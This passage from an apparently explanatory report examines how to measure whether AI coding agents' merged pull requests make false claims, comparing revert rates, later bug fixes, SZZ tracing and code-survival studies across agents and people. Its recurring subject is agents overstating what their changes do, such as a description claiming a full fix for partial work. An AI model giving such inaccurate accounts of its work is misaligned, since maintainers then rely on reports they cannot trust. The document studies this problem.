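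He and colleagues see the results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say they can't rule out some loss of quality. The company may have applied its AI label to safer changes, and counting reverts and quick fixes misses many defects, production incidents and maintenance problems. The results could mean that AI reviewers catch what people used to catch, or that the lost human reviews had caught little. They could also mean that more false claims are reaching the main code and nobody has noticed yet.

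### How often are agents' changes reverted?

Two sources from 2026 report revert rates for agents' changes, and Microsoft's figures are the clearer ones. Microsoft searched dotnet/runtime for merged pull requests that had "revert" in the title and named another pull request. Between May 2025 and March 2026, maintainers reverted 3 of the Copilot agent's 535 merged pull requests (0.6%) and 33 of the 4,251 others (0.8%).

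Microsoft says the difference isn't statistically meaningful and the search may slightly undercount reverts. With only three reverts, the agent's underlying revert rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 1.6%. The two groups also did different work, since maintainers tended to give the agent well-defined tasks and often had it write tests. About 59% of all the agent's pull requests dated from 2026, so many of the merged ones had been in the code for only weeks. By March 2026, most of the other pull requests probably involved AI too, according to the Microsoft engineer who wrote the report.

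*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) compares commits by agents and people in the same projects. It reports a revert rate of 1.1% for Claude Code, about a third below the human rate, while the rate for another agent, OpenHands, was 34% above the human rate. This suggests that a single figure for "AI code" would hide differences between agents. The study identifies bug fixes by keywords in the agents' own commit messages. If it identifies reverts that way too, its revert rates have the same problem as the company study's, because they measure how often agents undo changes, not how often others undo the agents' changes.

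Both comparisons also depend on knowing which code an AI wrote. In *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production*, Tran, Lewis and colleagues (2026) recorded which tool or person produced each piece of C++ code as developers at Google wrote it, so they didn't have to guess from commit messages. Their AI category includes code completion as well as agents, so a revert rate based on those records wouldn't describe agents alone.

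These rates don't show how many of the reverted changes had made false claims, but low revert rates limit how many false claims reverts can reveal. If 10% of an agent's merged changes make false claims and maintainers revert 0.6% of them all, reverts would catch only 6% of the changes with false claims, even if every reverted change had made one. At a revert rate of 1.6%, the limit is 16%.

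## Does a later bug fix show that the earlier change failed?

Developers often repair a faulty change and keep the rest of it, so bug fixes should expose more false claims than reverts do. But fixes are harder to interpret, because a revert's commit message usually identifies the change it removes, while a fix's message often describes only the fault. Someone then has to work out which earlier change caused it. In a busy project, developers can also fix the same file within days for unrelated reasons.

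### Candidate fixes and verified fixes

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues looked for fixes in the 30 days after each merge, using AIDev repositories with at least 500 stars. They first collected candidates. A later pull request was a candidate fix if it met four conditions:

1. Maintainers merged it into the same repository within 30 days of the original.
2. AIDev's label gives its purpose as a fix.
3. It edits at least one file that the original also edited.
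4. At least one shared file is something other than a changelog, a generated file or a list of dependency versions, since nearly every pull request touches those.

Many unrelated fixes meet these conditions. If somebody corrects the colour of the calendar's export button a week after the agent's time-zone edit, and both edits are in the same file, the button correction counts as a possible fix to the agent's edit.

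Two of the researchers then independently labelled 50 candidate pairs, reading the titles, descriptions, commit messages and edits to the shared files. They called the later pull request a "direct fix" if its purpose was to repair a defect, a regression or incomplete behaviour that the original had introduced or left behind. They agreed on 45 of the 50, with a kappa of 0.77. An AI judge built on Claude Opus 4.8 labelled the remaining candidates.

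Of 4,505 merged agent pull requests, 1,032 (22.9%) had a candidate fix, meaning a later change that was labeled a "fix" and touched a file the pull request had also touched. Only 203 (4.5%) had a verified fix, which is about one in five of those with a candidate. The rate was lower when each pull request was paired with each of its candidates, because one pull request can have several. Only about one pair in ten was a direct fix.

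| Agent | Merged pull requests | With a candidate fix | With a verified fix | Verified fixes opened by the same agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 2,049 | 24.8% | 5.5% | 59.2% of 125 |
| Cursor | 153 | 15.7% | 5.2% | 87.5% of 8 |
| Devin | 1,519 | 21.5% | 3.7% | 72.7% of 88 |
| GitHub Copilot | 721 | 23.4% | 3.5% | 95.0% of 40 |
| Claude Code | 63 | 4.8% | 3.2% | 0% of 2 |
| All | 4,505 | 22.9% | 4.5% | 69.6% of 263 |

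To test the judge, one researcher relabelled 50 new pairs that began with an agent's merge and 50 that began with a person's. In each set, the judge had labelled 30 pairs as direct fixes, and the researcher agreed on 27 of them, a precision of 90%. Correcting for the judge's false positives lowers the 4.5% to about 4.1%.

A verified fix is good evidence that something was wrong with the original change, but weaker evidence that the description was false, because the definition includes faults the change "left behind". Suppose the calendar agent had written "Fixes the shifted hour for events in Europe", and a later pull request extended the correction to Chile. The judge could reasonably call that a direct fix of incomplete behaviour, although the agent never claimed to have fixed events there.

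Even so, fixes could reveal far more false claims than reverts. If 10% of merged changes have false claims, fixes can reveal at most 45% of them, compared with 6% for reverts at dotnet/runtime.

### Fixes that the search missed

When the judge reported a fix, it was right 90% of the time, but this precision figure doesn't measure how many fixes the study missed.

Some of those will be among the candidates the judge rejected. The judge had rejected only 20 of the 50 relabelled agent pairs, and the published kappa of 0.78 suggests that the researcher disagreed with two or three of those rejections. If the judge was wrong that often across the roughly 2,300 agent pairs it rejected, it missed about as many fixes as it found, but 20 pairs are far too few to establish that.

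Fixes did not become candidates if they came after 30 days, changed only other files, were part of a pull request with a different label, or were committed by a maintainer without a pull request. Because the count misses these fixes, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues treat their verified rates as minimums. Nobody estimated how many fixes were missed.

Requiring a fix to share a file with the earlier change probably misses some faulty changes. Lyu, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating SZZ Implementations*, studied Linux kernel bug fixes whose developers had named the commit at fault. Over 13% of the faulty commits had no file in common with the fix.

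The study's dates may also have distorted the last column of the table. The data include agents' pull requests up to 30 July 2025 but human ones only up to 28 June, so the search apparently couldn't link a person's fix in July to an agent's merge in June. That would inflate the share of fixes that agents made themselves, especially for Copilot, whose verified fixes all come from the later part of the data.

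Rahman and colleagues report very different results on who does the follow-up work. They counted every pull request that modified an agent's code within 30 days, whatever its purpose. Agents opened 25.5% of the pull requests that modified Devin's code and 13.3% of those that modified other agents' code. Both findings could be right, since theirs covers all later work and the other covers only verified fixes.

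### Agents and people in the same repositories

To compare agent and human work fairly, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cut off both sets of pull requests at 28 June. Within 30 days, 74 of 2,012 agent merges (3.68%) had a verified fix, compared with 95 of 4,063 human merges (2.34%). These figures give an unadjusted odds ratio of 1.59.

But agents and people don't work on the same mix of projects, and some projects fix everything quickly. In this invented example, the author makes no difference at all:

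| | Agent changes later fixed | Human changes later fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Busy project | 80 of 800 (10%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| Quiet project | 4 of 200 (2%) | 16 of 800 (2%) |
| Both projects | 84 of 1,000 (8.4%) | 36 of 1,000 (3.6%) |

The odds ratio is 1 within each repository, but the bottom row gives about 2.5, only because the agent did most of its work in the busy project. Stratifying by repository removes this effect by comparing agents with people inside each repository and then combining the results, giving more weight to repositories with plenty of data on both.

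In the real data, stratifying across 218 repositories gave an odds ratio of 1.62 (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39). The unstratified ratio was 1.59, so the mix of projects can't explain much of the gap. The interval is wide, from slightly higher odds for agents to more than double. The result is mostly about Codex and Devin, because the June cut-off left only four Cursor merges and no verified fixes for Copilot.

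In other data, stratifying can reverse the difference. Rahman and colleagues counted any modification within 30 days and found one in 51.7% of Devin's pull requests, compared with 46.0% of human ones. In the 31 repositories that contained both, Devin's pull requests were less likely to be modified (odds ratio 0.86).

Their figure for all agents together, stratified by repository, was also 0.86, though the difference from 1 was not statistically significant. A reader who saw only that number might conclude that agent code needs slightly less attention after the merge, while one who saw only the 1.62 would conclude the opposite. The two figures come from different samples and measure different outcomes. Verified fixes are much better than modifications for judging claims, because most modifications don't repair anything.

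Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found an odds ratio of 1.41 using unverified candidates. Coincidental fixes seem to have made the difference smaller without hiding it. The difference won't always remain visible, as the placebo comparison in the company study showed.

Stratifying also doesn't remove differences between tasks. Within a repository, and after adjusting for the number of files, agent merges with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of a verified fix. If maintainers give agents harder or easier tasks than people, the 1.62 figure partly reflects that difference.

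### Tracing a bug back to its origin

Instead of starting from a merge and looking for fixes, researchers can start from a fix and look for the change that caused the bug. The standard method is SZZ, which takes its name from Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, who introduced it in 2005. It has four steps:

1. Find the commits that fix bugs, usually by matching them to bug reports.
2. List the lines that each fix deleted or changed.
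3. For each line, ask the project's history which commit last changed it. Git's "blame" command does this.
4. Discard commits that can't be responsible, such as those made after the bug report.

Suppose an agent adds reminders to the calendar and claims that they go out 30 minutes before each event. Its condition leaves out the 30th minute, so every reminder is a minute late. The line then changes twice:

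```python
if minutes_left<30:      # commit 1: the agent adds reminders
if minutes_left < 30:    # commit 2: a colleague tidies the spacing
if minutes_left <= 30:   # commit 3: the bug fix
```

The basic version of SZZ wrongly traces the bug to commit 2, in which the colleague only added two spaces. Without that commit, SZZ would correctly identify the agent's commit. Later versions ignore changes to spacing and comments, but other mistakes are harder to avoid.

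If the agent's code didn't handle cancelled events, the fix might add a check for them and delete nothing. SZZ then has no deleted line to trace. Lyu and colleagues found that 17.47% of the Linux fixes only added lines.

The commit that repairs the reminder might also reword an unrelated error message. SZZ would then mark the change that added the message as a source of the bug too. Rahman and colleagues cite a study in which up to 15% of bug fixes included unrelated changes.

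A change can cause a fault in code that it never touched. In one Linux case, a developer changed a constant that several files shared. Each file then needed a new unit conversion, but the developer missed one file. The fix edited that file, whose history doesn't contain the faulty commit.

To measure how often SZZ is right, researchers need fixes for bugs whose cause is known. Since October 2013, Linux developers have marked fixes with a "Fixes:" line that identifies the commit at fault. Lyu and colleagues used these lines to collect 76,046 fixes for testing SZZ. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle* (Rosa, Pascarella and colleagues, 2021) searched 19.6 million GitHub commits for messages in which a developer named the commit that introduced the bug, then tested SZZ on 1,115 of the fixes it found.

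In the table, precision is the share of blamed commits that were at fault, and recall is the share of faulty commits that SZZ found.

| | Precision, Linux | Recall, Linux | Precision, GitHub | Recall, GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic SZZ | 42% | 58% | 39% | 69% |
| R-SZZ, which ignores cosmetic edits and blames only the latest suspect | 59% | 45% | 66% | 57% |

More than half of the commits that basic SZZ flags as the source of a bug did not introduce it. R-SZZ is more precise, but in Linux about four in ten of the commits it flags are still wrong, and it misses more than half of the commits that did introduce bugs. When Rosa and colleagues also excluded commits made after the bug was reported, R-SZZ's precision on the GitHub fixes rose to 73%. Few projects could use this filter, because only 11% of the fixes in their full collection referred to a usable bug report.

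Looking further back in a line's history helps less than the spacing example suggests. Lyu and colleagues studied 17,552 cases in which SZZ had failed even though the commits had suitable lines to trace. They followed each line back to its first appearance, but found the commit that introduced the bug in only 17.7% of the cases. In many of the others, that commit had edited a different part of the same file or a different file.

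Anyone who labels agents' changes with SZZ would therefore get many labels wrong, even before considering what the changes claimed to do. SZZ's output also depends on small technical choices. Rahman and colleagues cite research in which switching the method Git uses to compare two versions of a file changed the output for 6% to 13% of bug fixes.

Even the developers' own links don't always identify a mistake. Lyu and colleagues read a sample of 383 links and judged that about four in five clearly pointed to the cause of the bug. In some of the rest, the blamed commit had only added a function that later became involved in a bug, or had worked until somebody changed other code.

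### Bug reports that aren't about bugs

Both methods depend on knowing which later changes are bug fixes, and projects' own labels are unreliable. Herzig, Just and Zeller (2013), in *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature*, checked 7,401 resolved reports from five open-source Java projects. They read the discussions and, where those left doubt, the code changes. Of the reports that the projects had filed as bugs, 33.8% were about something else:

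| What the "bug" report led to | Share of reports filed as bugs |
|---|---|
| A correction to faulty code | 66.2% |
| Other work, such as tests, clean-up or compatibility | 13.0% |
| An improvement to something that already worked | 9.0% |
| A change to documentation | 5.1% |
| A new feature | 3.9% |
| Restructured code | 2.8% |

In one report, someone complained that the web server Tomcat ignored a setting, but the program was fine and its documentation had misspelled the setting's name. Another report described a database query that used too much memory, and the developers responded with an algorithm that needed less. Herzig and colleagues counted that as an improvement because nothing had been defective, although a user whose server had run out of memory might well call it a bug. Their 33.8% therefore depends on how they defined "bug".

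Because of these mistakes, an average of 39% of the files marked as defective in the projects' records had never had a bug. Only 2.8% of the reports filed as feature requests turned out to be bugs, so the errors run mainly in one direction, and uncorrected labels would make code look worse than it is.

The study predates coding agents, but labels on recent commits can mislead in the same way. Rahman and colleagues describe a commit entitled "fix: update PHP SDK code style to fix failing workflow". It made the first change to 128 lines that Devin had written, and 111 of its edits did not alter the code's structure. The commit repaired a failing automated check, but the problem was the code's style, not its behaviour. A search for "fix" would count this commit against Devin. Studies of how long code survives depend even more on how well keywords and AI models recognise a commit's purpose.

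Labels can also miss real fixes. *The Missing Links* (Bachmann, Bird and colleagues, 2010) points out that developers don't always record which commits fix bugs, so the recorded fixes may be a biased sample. Lyu and colleagues cite a study by Herbold and colleagues, which found that half of the commits SZZ's first step identified as bug fixes weren't fixes, and that the step missed about a fifth of the real ones.

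### When a fix follows a true claim

Even if the later change is correctly linked to the earlier one and is a repair, the earlier change's description may have been true, for at least three reasons.

First, code may need a fix because the world has changed since the merge. If a country abolishes summer time a month after the calendar merge, calendar exports for that country will be wrong until somebody edits the agent's lines, even though the claim was true when the maintainer accepted it. Changes elsewhere in the program can have the same effect.

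A fix can also concern another part of the pull request. If a pull request corrects a time-zone error and adds an export button, a later fix to the button doesn't show that the time-zone correction failed. Takerngsaksiri's judge decided whether a later change repaired the earlier one, but it did not identify which sentence of the description was wrong.

Finally, the author may simply be carrying on with planned work. Rahman and colleagues examined 20 commits in which Devin modified code that Devin had written, and 20 in which Copilot modified its own code. One researcher compared each commit with the description of the original pull request:

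| What the later commit did | Devin | Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Continued the same feature or fix | 7 | 4 |
| Was the next in a series of similar pull requests | 7 | 2 |
| Later maintenance | 6 | 14 |

For Devin, 14 of the 20 belonged to the original work. This fits the timing: Devin's changes to its own code came a median of 2.8 days after the merge, compared with 42 days for Copilot's. Counting every early change to the same code as a repair would penalise Devin for working in stages.

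The sample is small, and 12 of the 20 Copilot commits came from one repository. It also covers modifications of every kind, so it doesn't show that 70% of Devin's bug fixes are false alarms. A judge who reads both pull requests should exclude most planned work, since Takerngsaksiri's definition has a separate label for a later change that extends the earlier one without fixing a defect.

The seven commits that continued the same feature or fix are the hardest to interpret, because the same code could follow from an accurate description or an overstated one. For example, an agent might correct European time zones in exported events and finish the rest two days later. If the first commit was described as "Fixes exported events shifting by an hour", the claim was probably too strong. "Corrects European time zones, others to follow" would have been true, with the second commit as the planned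 follow-up.

### How often do people's bug fixes fail?

Bad fixes were common long before coding agents. Gu, Barr and colleagues (2010), in *Has the Bug Really Been Fixed?*, searched the bug databases of the open-source projects Ant, AspectJ and Rhino. They counted a fix as bad if it failed to remove the bug or created a new one, and found that bad fixes made up as much as 9% of all bugs.

This is the share of bugs that come from bad fixes, which can differ considerably from the share of fixes that are bad. For example, if 90 of a project's 1,000 recorded bugs come from bad fixes, that is 9% of the bugs, but if developers attempted only 600 fixes, 15% of their fixes were bad.

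The blog post *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011) cites an estimate by the software researcher Capers Jones that roughly 7% of repairs introduce a new defect, and that the share exceeds 20% in very complex, badly structured programs. The estimate leaves out repairs that do no harm but don't work, like the calendar edit in a function that the export never calls.

Neither number is a fair benchmark for the 4.5% of agent merges with a verified fix. That figure covers new features and documentation as well as bug fixes, and it counts only faults that somebody found and fixed in a traceable way within 30 days. The closest human comparison is still the 2.34% in the same study, because both rates were produced with the same filters and judge. A comparison of bug fixes alone would be more useful, because that is where a second repair comes closest to contradicting what the first one claimed.

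## Does code that stays unchanged work as claimed?

Code survival, or how long merged lines stay unmodified, is easy to measure at scale because Git records every edit. But developers edit working code to extend it and leave broken code alone when nobody runs it. The calendar's correct export code will change if somebody adds a spreadsheet format, while the agent's edit to a function that the export never calls could stay untouched for years.

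Survival is therefore weak evidence about a claim unless we know why people made each edit. In an invented example, 10% of merged changes make false claims, and within six months developers edit 40% of those changes and 30% of the others. An unedited change then has an 8.7% chance of making a false claim and an edited one has a 12.9% chance, both close to the original 10%. Nobody knows the real shares, because the survival studies didn't check whether the code did what its description said.

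Developers may even intend code to be short-lived. *Agentic Much?* (2026) points out that producing code with agents takes so little effort that developers can build several prototypes before choosing one. The discarded prototypes would look like failures in a survival study, even though they served their purpose.

Survival also depends on where the code is. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (*Will It Survive?*, 2026) tried to predict which files changed by agents would be edited again. Given one file that was later edited and one that wasn't, a model using only each file's size and number of recent changes ranked them correctly 78% of the time. Models using the words in the code did so about 70% of the time. Lines in test files also lasted longer than other lines. An agent that mostly writes tests, or works in parts of a project that rarely change, would therefore have a good survival record whether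 or not its claims were true.

### How survival analysis works

When a study ends, many lines are still unmodified. A line merged a month before the end has had little time to change. Counting unmodified lines as permanent survivors would overstate how long code lasts, and leaving them out would understate it. Survival analysis treats them as censored, which means that each line counts for the time it was observed and then drops out of the calculation.

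Suppose a study watches ten lines of the calendar's code, some of them merged shortly before the study ends:

| Days since merge | Lines still watched and unmodified | Lines edited that day | Share that escaped | Estimated survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 90% |
| 40 | 7 | 1 | 6/7 | 77% |
| 90 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 51% |

Two lines drop out between days 10 and 40, and three more between days 40 and 90. The estimate multiplies the shares that escaped:

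survival = (1 − 1/10) × (1 − 1/7) × (1 − 1/3) = 51%

This is the Kaplan-Meier estimate, and plotting it over time gives a survival curve. Counting all seven unedited lines as survivors would give 70%. Leaving out the five lines the study couldn't follow to day 90 would give 40%. The method assumes that lines that drop out early would have changed at the same rate as the rest. This fails if, for instance, an agent's newest code is better than its older code.

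Researchers usually compare two groups using a hazard ratio. The hazard is the rate at which developers edit the lines that are still unmodified at a given moment, and the ratio is the agent rate divided by the human rate. Agent code lasts longer than human code if the ratio is below 1, and is edited sooner if it is above 1. If developers edit 2 in every 1,000 unmodified human lines each day, about 70% of those lines survive for 180 days. About 75% of agent lines would survive that long with a ratio of 0.8, and about 58% with a ratio of 1.5.

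Researchers usually estimate the ratio with Cox regression. They can stratify it by repository, as in the studies of follow-up fixes, so that it compares agent lines only with human lines in the same project. The result is an average over time, which can hide changes in the ratio. In *Will It Survive?*, the ratio was 1.01 in the first 14 days after the merge, 0.85 from then until day 90, and 0.65 afterwards.

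### Three conflicting results

*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) followed lines added to 182 open-source repositories between May 2025 and May 2026. Each repository had at least three months of agent activity. Within repositories, the hazard ratio was 1.11 (95% interval 0.85 to 1.45), so there was no clear difference between agent and human code.

In the raw counts, 75.8% of agents' lines survived, compared with 65.6% of human lines. But the agent lines were newer on average, so they had less time to change. The counts also combine projects that rewrite their code at very different rates.

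The reasons for the edits did differ. Xia and Miller looked separately at corrective maintenance, which covers bug fixes, security fixes and reverts. They report that agent lines received it at a 46% higher rate in one place and a 49% higher rate in another. Both figures are in the same version of the paper and come from different models. The models differ in how they treat a line that a developer rewrites for another reason, such as adding a feature:

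- The Cox model (49%) stops watching the line, so it measures the rate of corrections among lines that nobody has edited yet.
- The Fine-Gray model (46%) keeps the line in the calculation as one that no correction reached, so it is closer to the share of all lines that receive a correction.

Both estimates are imprecise. The interval runs from 5% to 112% for the 49% figure and from 2% to 108% for the 46% figure. The gap is also small in absolute terms. By 180 days after the merge, bug-fixing commits had changed 4.0% of agent lines and 2.7% of human lines.

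Xia and Miller also found that developers edited agent code more, relative to human code, in projects that merged a larger share of pull requests without review. For each 10-percentage-point increase in that share, the hazard ratio was about 6% higher. This ratio includes edits of every kind, including new features, so it doesn't show that unreviewed agent code needed more repairs. The association was barely statistically significant, and the six project characteristics in the model together explained only 6% of the variation between projects.

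*Will It Survive?* follows 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 AIDev repositories until the end of 2025. Agent lines lasted longer than human lines when each pull request had equal weight, with a hazard ratio within repositories of 0.83 (0.75 to 0.93). The advantage came mainly from Copilot and Codex, while Devin's code, with a ratio of 0.95, did not clearly differ from human code. When each line had equal weight instead, the overall ratio was 0.91 and no longer statistically significant.

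Popescu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in a study that Rahman and colleagues describe. They took the first commit of each pull request and checked whether all its added lines were still unchanged after three days, one week and three weeks. Human commits passed more often than commits from any of the five agents studied, but the differences were small.

Requiring every line to survive makes the result depend on commit size. If each line has a 1% chance of being edited, independently of the others, a ten-line commit has a 90% chance of surviving unchanged and a hundred-line commit has a 37% chance. The three-week limit also affects the result, since agent code in *Will It Survive?* had no advantage in the first two weeks either.

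### Nine choices and 88 analyses

In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman and colleagues tested how far measurement choices could explain such disagreements. They reanalyzed the 215 repositories from *Will It Survive?* and the 854,139 lines that 2,802 merged pull requests had added to them, this time including third-party and generated code. Because they reused the same data, their results show how much measurement choices can change the answer, but are not independent evidence about agents.

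They divided the agents into two groups. One contained Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, which developers supervise to varying degrees, and the other contained only Devin, which takes on whole tasks. They then varied nine choices:

| Choice | Example of its effect |
|---|---|
| How to follow a line through later commits | Following its position in the file roughly doubled the number of recorded edits |
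| Whether to include third-party and generated files | Developers had edited 46.5% of human lines with these files and 25.0% without them |
| Whether to count lines, blocks of lines or pull requests | Devin's hazard ratio ranged from 0.90 to 1.56 |
| What counts as an edit | 18.8% of the edits to a line's content changed only spacing |
| How to infer the reason for an edit | Keyword rules found different reasons for edits to Devin's code and human code, but language models didn't |
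| Whether to compare code across or within repositories | Devin's ratio per line was 0.90 across them and 1.06 within them |
| How to calculate uncertainty | The number of analyses in which Devin's code changed significantly sooner fell from 15 to 3 |
| How long to follow the code | Requiring eight months of follow-up raised Devin's ratio per line from 0.90 to 1.70 |
| How to identify who made an edit | The agents' share of edits to supervised agents' code was 11.4%, or 16.3% when co-author credits counted |

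Rahman and colleagues combined the choices that define a survival comparison into 88 analyses, 44 for each group of agents. Half of the analyses compared code across repositories, and the other half compared code within repositories. The researchers varied the other choices separately.

Some methods of tracking edits were less accurate than others. Inserting a line at the top of a file moves every line below it down, and a tool that follows line numbers can mistake the move for an edit to each of those lines. When one of the researchers read the history of 300 lines, only 36% of the edits that this method had reported were real, compared with 99% for a method that followed the lines themselves.

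Most of the apparent advantage of agent code came from how often projects rebuilt generated files. Nearly all the third-party and generated lines were in human pull requests, most of them in a single bundled file, and projects replace such files in bulk when they rebuild them. Across repositories, the hazard ratio for agents was about 0.38 with these lines included and about 0.9 without them.

### One very large pull request

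The choice of what to count is harder, because each option answers a sensible question. One Devin pull request, in a project called pdfme, added 36,537 lines. That was 41.7% of all the Devin lines in the study, and developers later edited very few of them:

| Devin's pull requests | Share of Devin's lines | Share of those lines later edited |
|---|---|---|
| The pdfme pull request | 41.7% | 4.8% |
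| The five largest, including pdfme | 50.2% | 5.5% |
| The other 407 | 49.8% | 37.5% |

With every line weighted equally, developers edited 21.5% of Devin's lines and 25.0% of human lines. Devin's lower figure depends heavily on five of its 412 pull requests, and the code in the others was much less durable.

Rahman and colleagues calculated Devin's hazard ratio across repositories in three ways:

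| What counts equally | Hazard ratio | 95% interval | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each line | 0.90 | 0.43 to 1.89 | Devin's code lasts slightly longer |
| Each pull request | 1.19 | 0.91 to 1.55 | Developers edit it somewhat sooner |
| Each block of consecutive added lines | 1.56 | 1.07 to 2.28 | Developers edit it much sooner |

A large pull request has less influence when each block counts equally, because it can add thousands of lines in a few long blocks. Removing just the pdfme pull request raises the per-line ratio from 0.90 to 1.42. Only the result for blocks is statistically significant.

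The pull request is probably the best unit for judging claims, because each one has a single description, however many lines it adds. Lines may be a more useful unit for planning maintenance.

The effect of requiring eight months of follow-up has the same cause. The requirement excludes 142 pull requests merged too late to qualify, including the one in pdfme. When Rahman and colleagues excluded those 142 but followed the rest for only five months, the ratio was 1.72, almost the same as with the longer follow-up, so the effect doesn't show that Devin's code deteriorates over time.

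### Why 15 significant results became three

Survival studies can have hundreds of thousands of lines and still contain little information, because one decision can change many lines at once. Suppose an agent has written 1,000 lines in each of ten repositories, and one team reformats its whole project. That changes 1,000 of the 10,000 lines, or 10%. Treating the lines as independent gives a 95% interval of about 9.4% to 10.6%. If the repositories are treated as the independent observations instead, the sample is one change in ten, and the interval runs from below 1% to about 45%.

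When lines in the same repository tend to change together, clustering by repository widens the uncertainty interval around the hazard ratio without changing the ratio itself. For Devin's ratio of 0.90 per line, treating all lines as independent gave an interval of 0.88 to 0.91, which looks like firm evidence that its code lasts longer than human code. Clustering by repository widened the interval to 0.43 to 1.89, which is consistent with developers editing Devin's code at anywhere from less than half to nearly twice the human rate.

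Rahman and colleagues applied three versions of this calculation to the 22 analyses that compared Devin's code with human code across repositories:

| Assumption about the lines | Devin's code lasts longer | No clear difference | Developers edit it sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| All are independent | 5 | 2 | 15 |
| Those in the same pull request may change together | 0 | 13 | 9 |
| Those in the same repository may change together | 1 | 18 | 3 |

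Accounting for which pull request the code came from isn't enough, because a single reformatting can affect code from many pull requests. The three results that were still "sooner" after clustering by repository all came from counting blocks of lines.

Rahman and colleagues tested whether those three results could be due to chance by shuffling the labels that showed which pull requests were Devin's and repeating the analyses 500 times. About 35% of the shuffles produced at least three such results, so chance could easily explain the original three.

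Even a large number of lines can be weak evidence, because edit rates vary so much between projects. In the repository wandb/weave, developers edited 17% of the supervised agents' lines and 93% of the human ones. In lyqht/mini-qr, they edited 73% of the supervised agents' lines and 1% of the human ones. A study with only a few such projects could get opposite results depending on which ones it included.

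Comparing code within repositories removes the differences between projects but leaves less data, because only 31 repositories contained both Devin's code and human code. After clustering, none of the 22 analyses within repositories found a clear difference. However, the main comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if Devin's hazard ratio was below 0.32 or above 3.13. The study would probably have missed a difference even if developers were editing Devin's code at twice the human rate.

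### Classifying the reason for an edit

Researchers usually infer the reason for an edit from its commit message, since they have too many commits to review by hand. The traditional method uses keyword rules, which classify an edit as corrective if its message contains "fix" or "bug".

Small details of these rules can create false findings. *Will It Survive?* describes a rule that treated "auth", short for authentication, as a sign of preventive security work. When the rule also matched parts of words, it matched "Co-authored-by", the line that agents add to their commits, and the share of edits to agent code classed as preventive rose from 3.9% to 29.7%.

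Rahman and colleagues compared keyword rules with three language models for classifying the 5,303 commits that first modified the lines in their study. The models could classify each commit as corrective, adaptive (adding features or meeting new requirements), perfective (improving existing features) or preventive. One researcher labelled 618 of the commits by hand without seeing the automatic labels, and a second person labelled 100 of those.

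| Comparison | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|
| Keyword rules and the first researcher | 0.38 |
| Language models, alone or combined, and the first researcher | 0.69 to 0.72 |
| The two people | 0.68 |

The models therefore agreed with a person about as well as a second person did. They did roughly as well when they saw only the commit message, so their advantage over keyword rules didn't come from reading the code. Keyword rules mostly erred by labelling other commits as fixes. They labelled 584 commits corrective when all three models agreed on a different label (adaptive or perfective), and made the opposite error in only 57 cases.

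People are still needed when several models label the commits, because the models tend to make the same mistakes. When all three models gave the same label, it matched the researcher's 86% of the time. When only two agreed, their label matched 54% of the time. These split decisions made up about 15% of the labelled commits, so a study could reasonably have people check only those.

The choice of classifier also decided whether Devin looked different. Keyword rules found that developers edited Devin's code for different reasons from human code, with slightly fewer fixes. None of the language models confirmed this. After correction for the errors of the models' majority vote, the estimated share of edits that were corrective was almost identical:

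| Code written by | Corrective share of edits | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised agents | 24.0% | 19.8% to 27.6% |
| Devin | 24.4% | 19.5% to 29.3% |
| People | 23.6% | 20.6% to 26.7% |

About three-quarters of the edits to each group's code were not repairs, so counting an edit as a sign of failure would usually be wrong.

In the hand-labelled commits, 28.1% of edits to supervised agents' code were classed as corrective, compared with 21.1% of edits to human code. The models' classifications showed a similar gap in those commits but none in the thousands that nobody had labelled by hand, so the gap was probably due to chance in the sampling.

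The 49% higher correction rate that Xia and Miller found may not conflict with these results, because their rate counts lines, while the shares in the table count each modifying commit once. A bug fix that rewrites 500 lines therefore affects their result 500 times as much as a one-line fix. Agent code could need an ordinary number of fixes and still have more lines rewritten if each fix is larger.

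The classifier could also explain part of the difference. Xia and Miller classified commits with rules based on file types, message prefixes and keywords, and used a language model for unclear cases. When Rahman and colleagues repeated the comparison on their own data, agent lines had a corrective hazard ratio of 0.68 with labels based mainly on keywords and 1.37 with labels from language models. These ratios are on opposite sides of 1, though neither was statistically significant. Xia and Miller's rules may be better, since their labels agreed with one author's reading of 100 commits at a kappa of 0.94. That is surprisingly high, because two people in Rahman and colleagues' study reached a kappa of only 0.68, although the categories were different.

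### Results that held up

The supervised agents' code seemed to last longer than human code under nearly every combination of choices, with a hazard ratio below 1 in 42 of the 44 analyses. Both exceptions counted blocks of lines and followed them by line number, which is the unreliable method. After clustering by repository, the advantage was statistically significant in 24 of the 44 analyses, and one of the exceptions showed a significant disadvantage. Shuffling the labels rarely produced so many favourable results.

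Most edits to agent code also came from people, by every count Rahman and colleagues made. People made 87.7% of the commits that modified it. The agents' share was largest, at 29.9%, among pull requests that modified Devin's code within a week of the merge. That share was 37.7% when a follow-up counted once for each earlier pull request it modified. The agents' share may already be growing. In Xia and Miller's data, which run to May 2026, agents made nearly half of the edits to agent lines.

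The longer survival of supervised agents' code comes mainly from Copilot. In the 53 repositories that contained both Copilot's code and human code, Copilot's code had a hazard ratio of 0.65 (0.46 to 0.95), while the intervals for Codex, Cursor and Claude Code all included 1. Differences in file age, recent file activity or the share of tests explained little of the supervised agents' advantage. *Will It Survive?* suggests that developers may take more responsibility for code when they assign the task and review the result themselves, but nobody has tested this. Even if they do, that would not show that Copilot's descriptions are more often true, because code that nobody runs can stay unchanged even when the claim about it is false.

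## How long must a change run without trouble before that counts as evidence?

A period without trouble supports a claim only if a false claim would probably have caused trouble by then. A week without trouble may be enough to rule out a common fault in code that runs thousands of times an hour, but it provides almost no evidence about code that runs one night a year.

### From a fault to a report

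Suppose the calendar agent's fix gives the wrong time for events in the hour that repeats when clocks go back in autumn. Four things have to happen in production, the live system that people use, before anyone can count that fault against the agent's claim:

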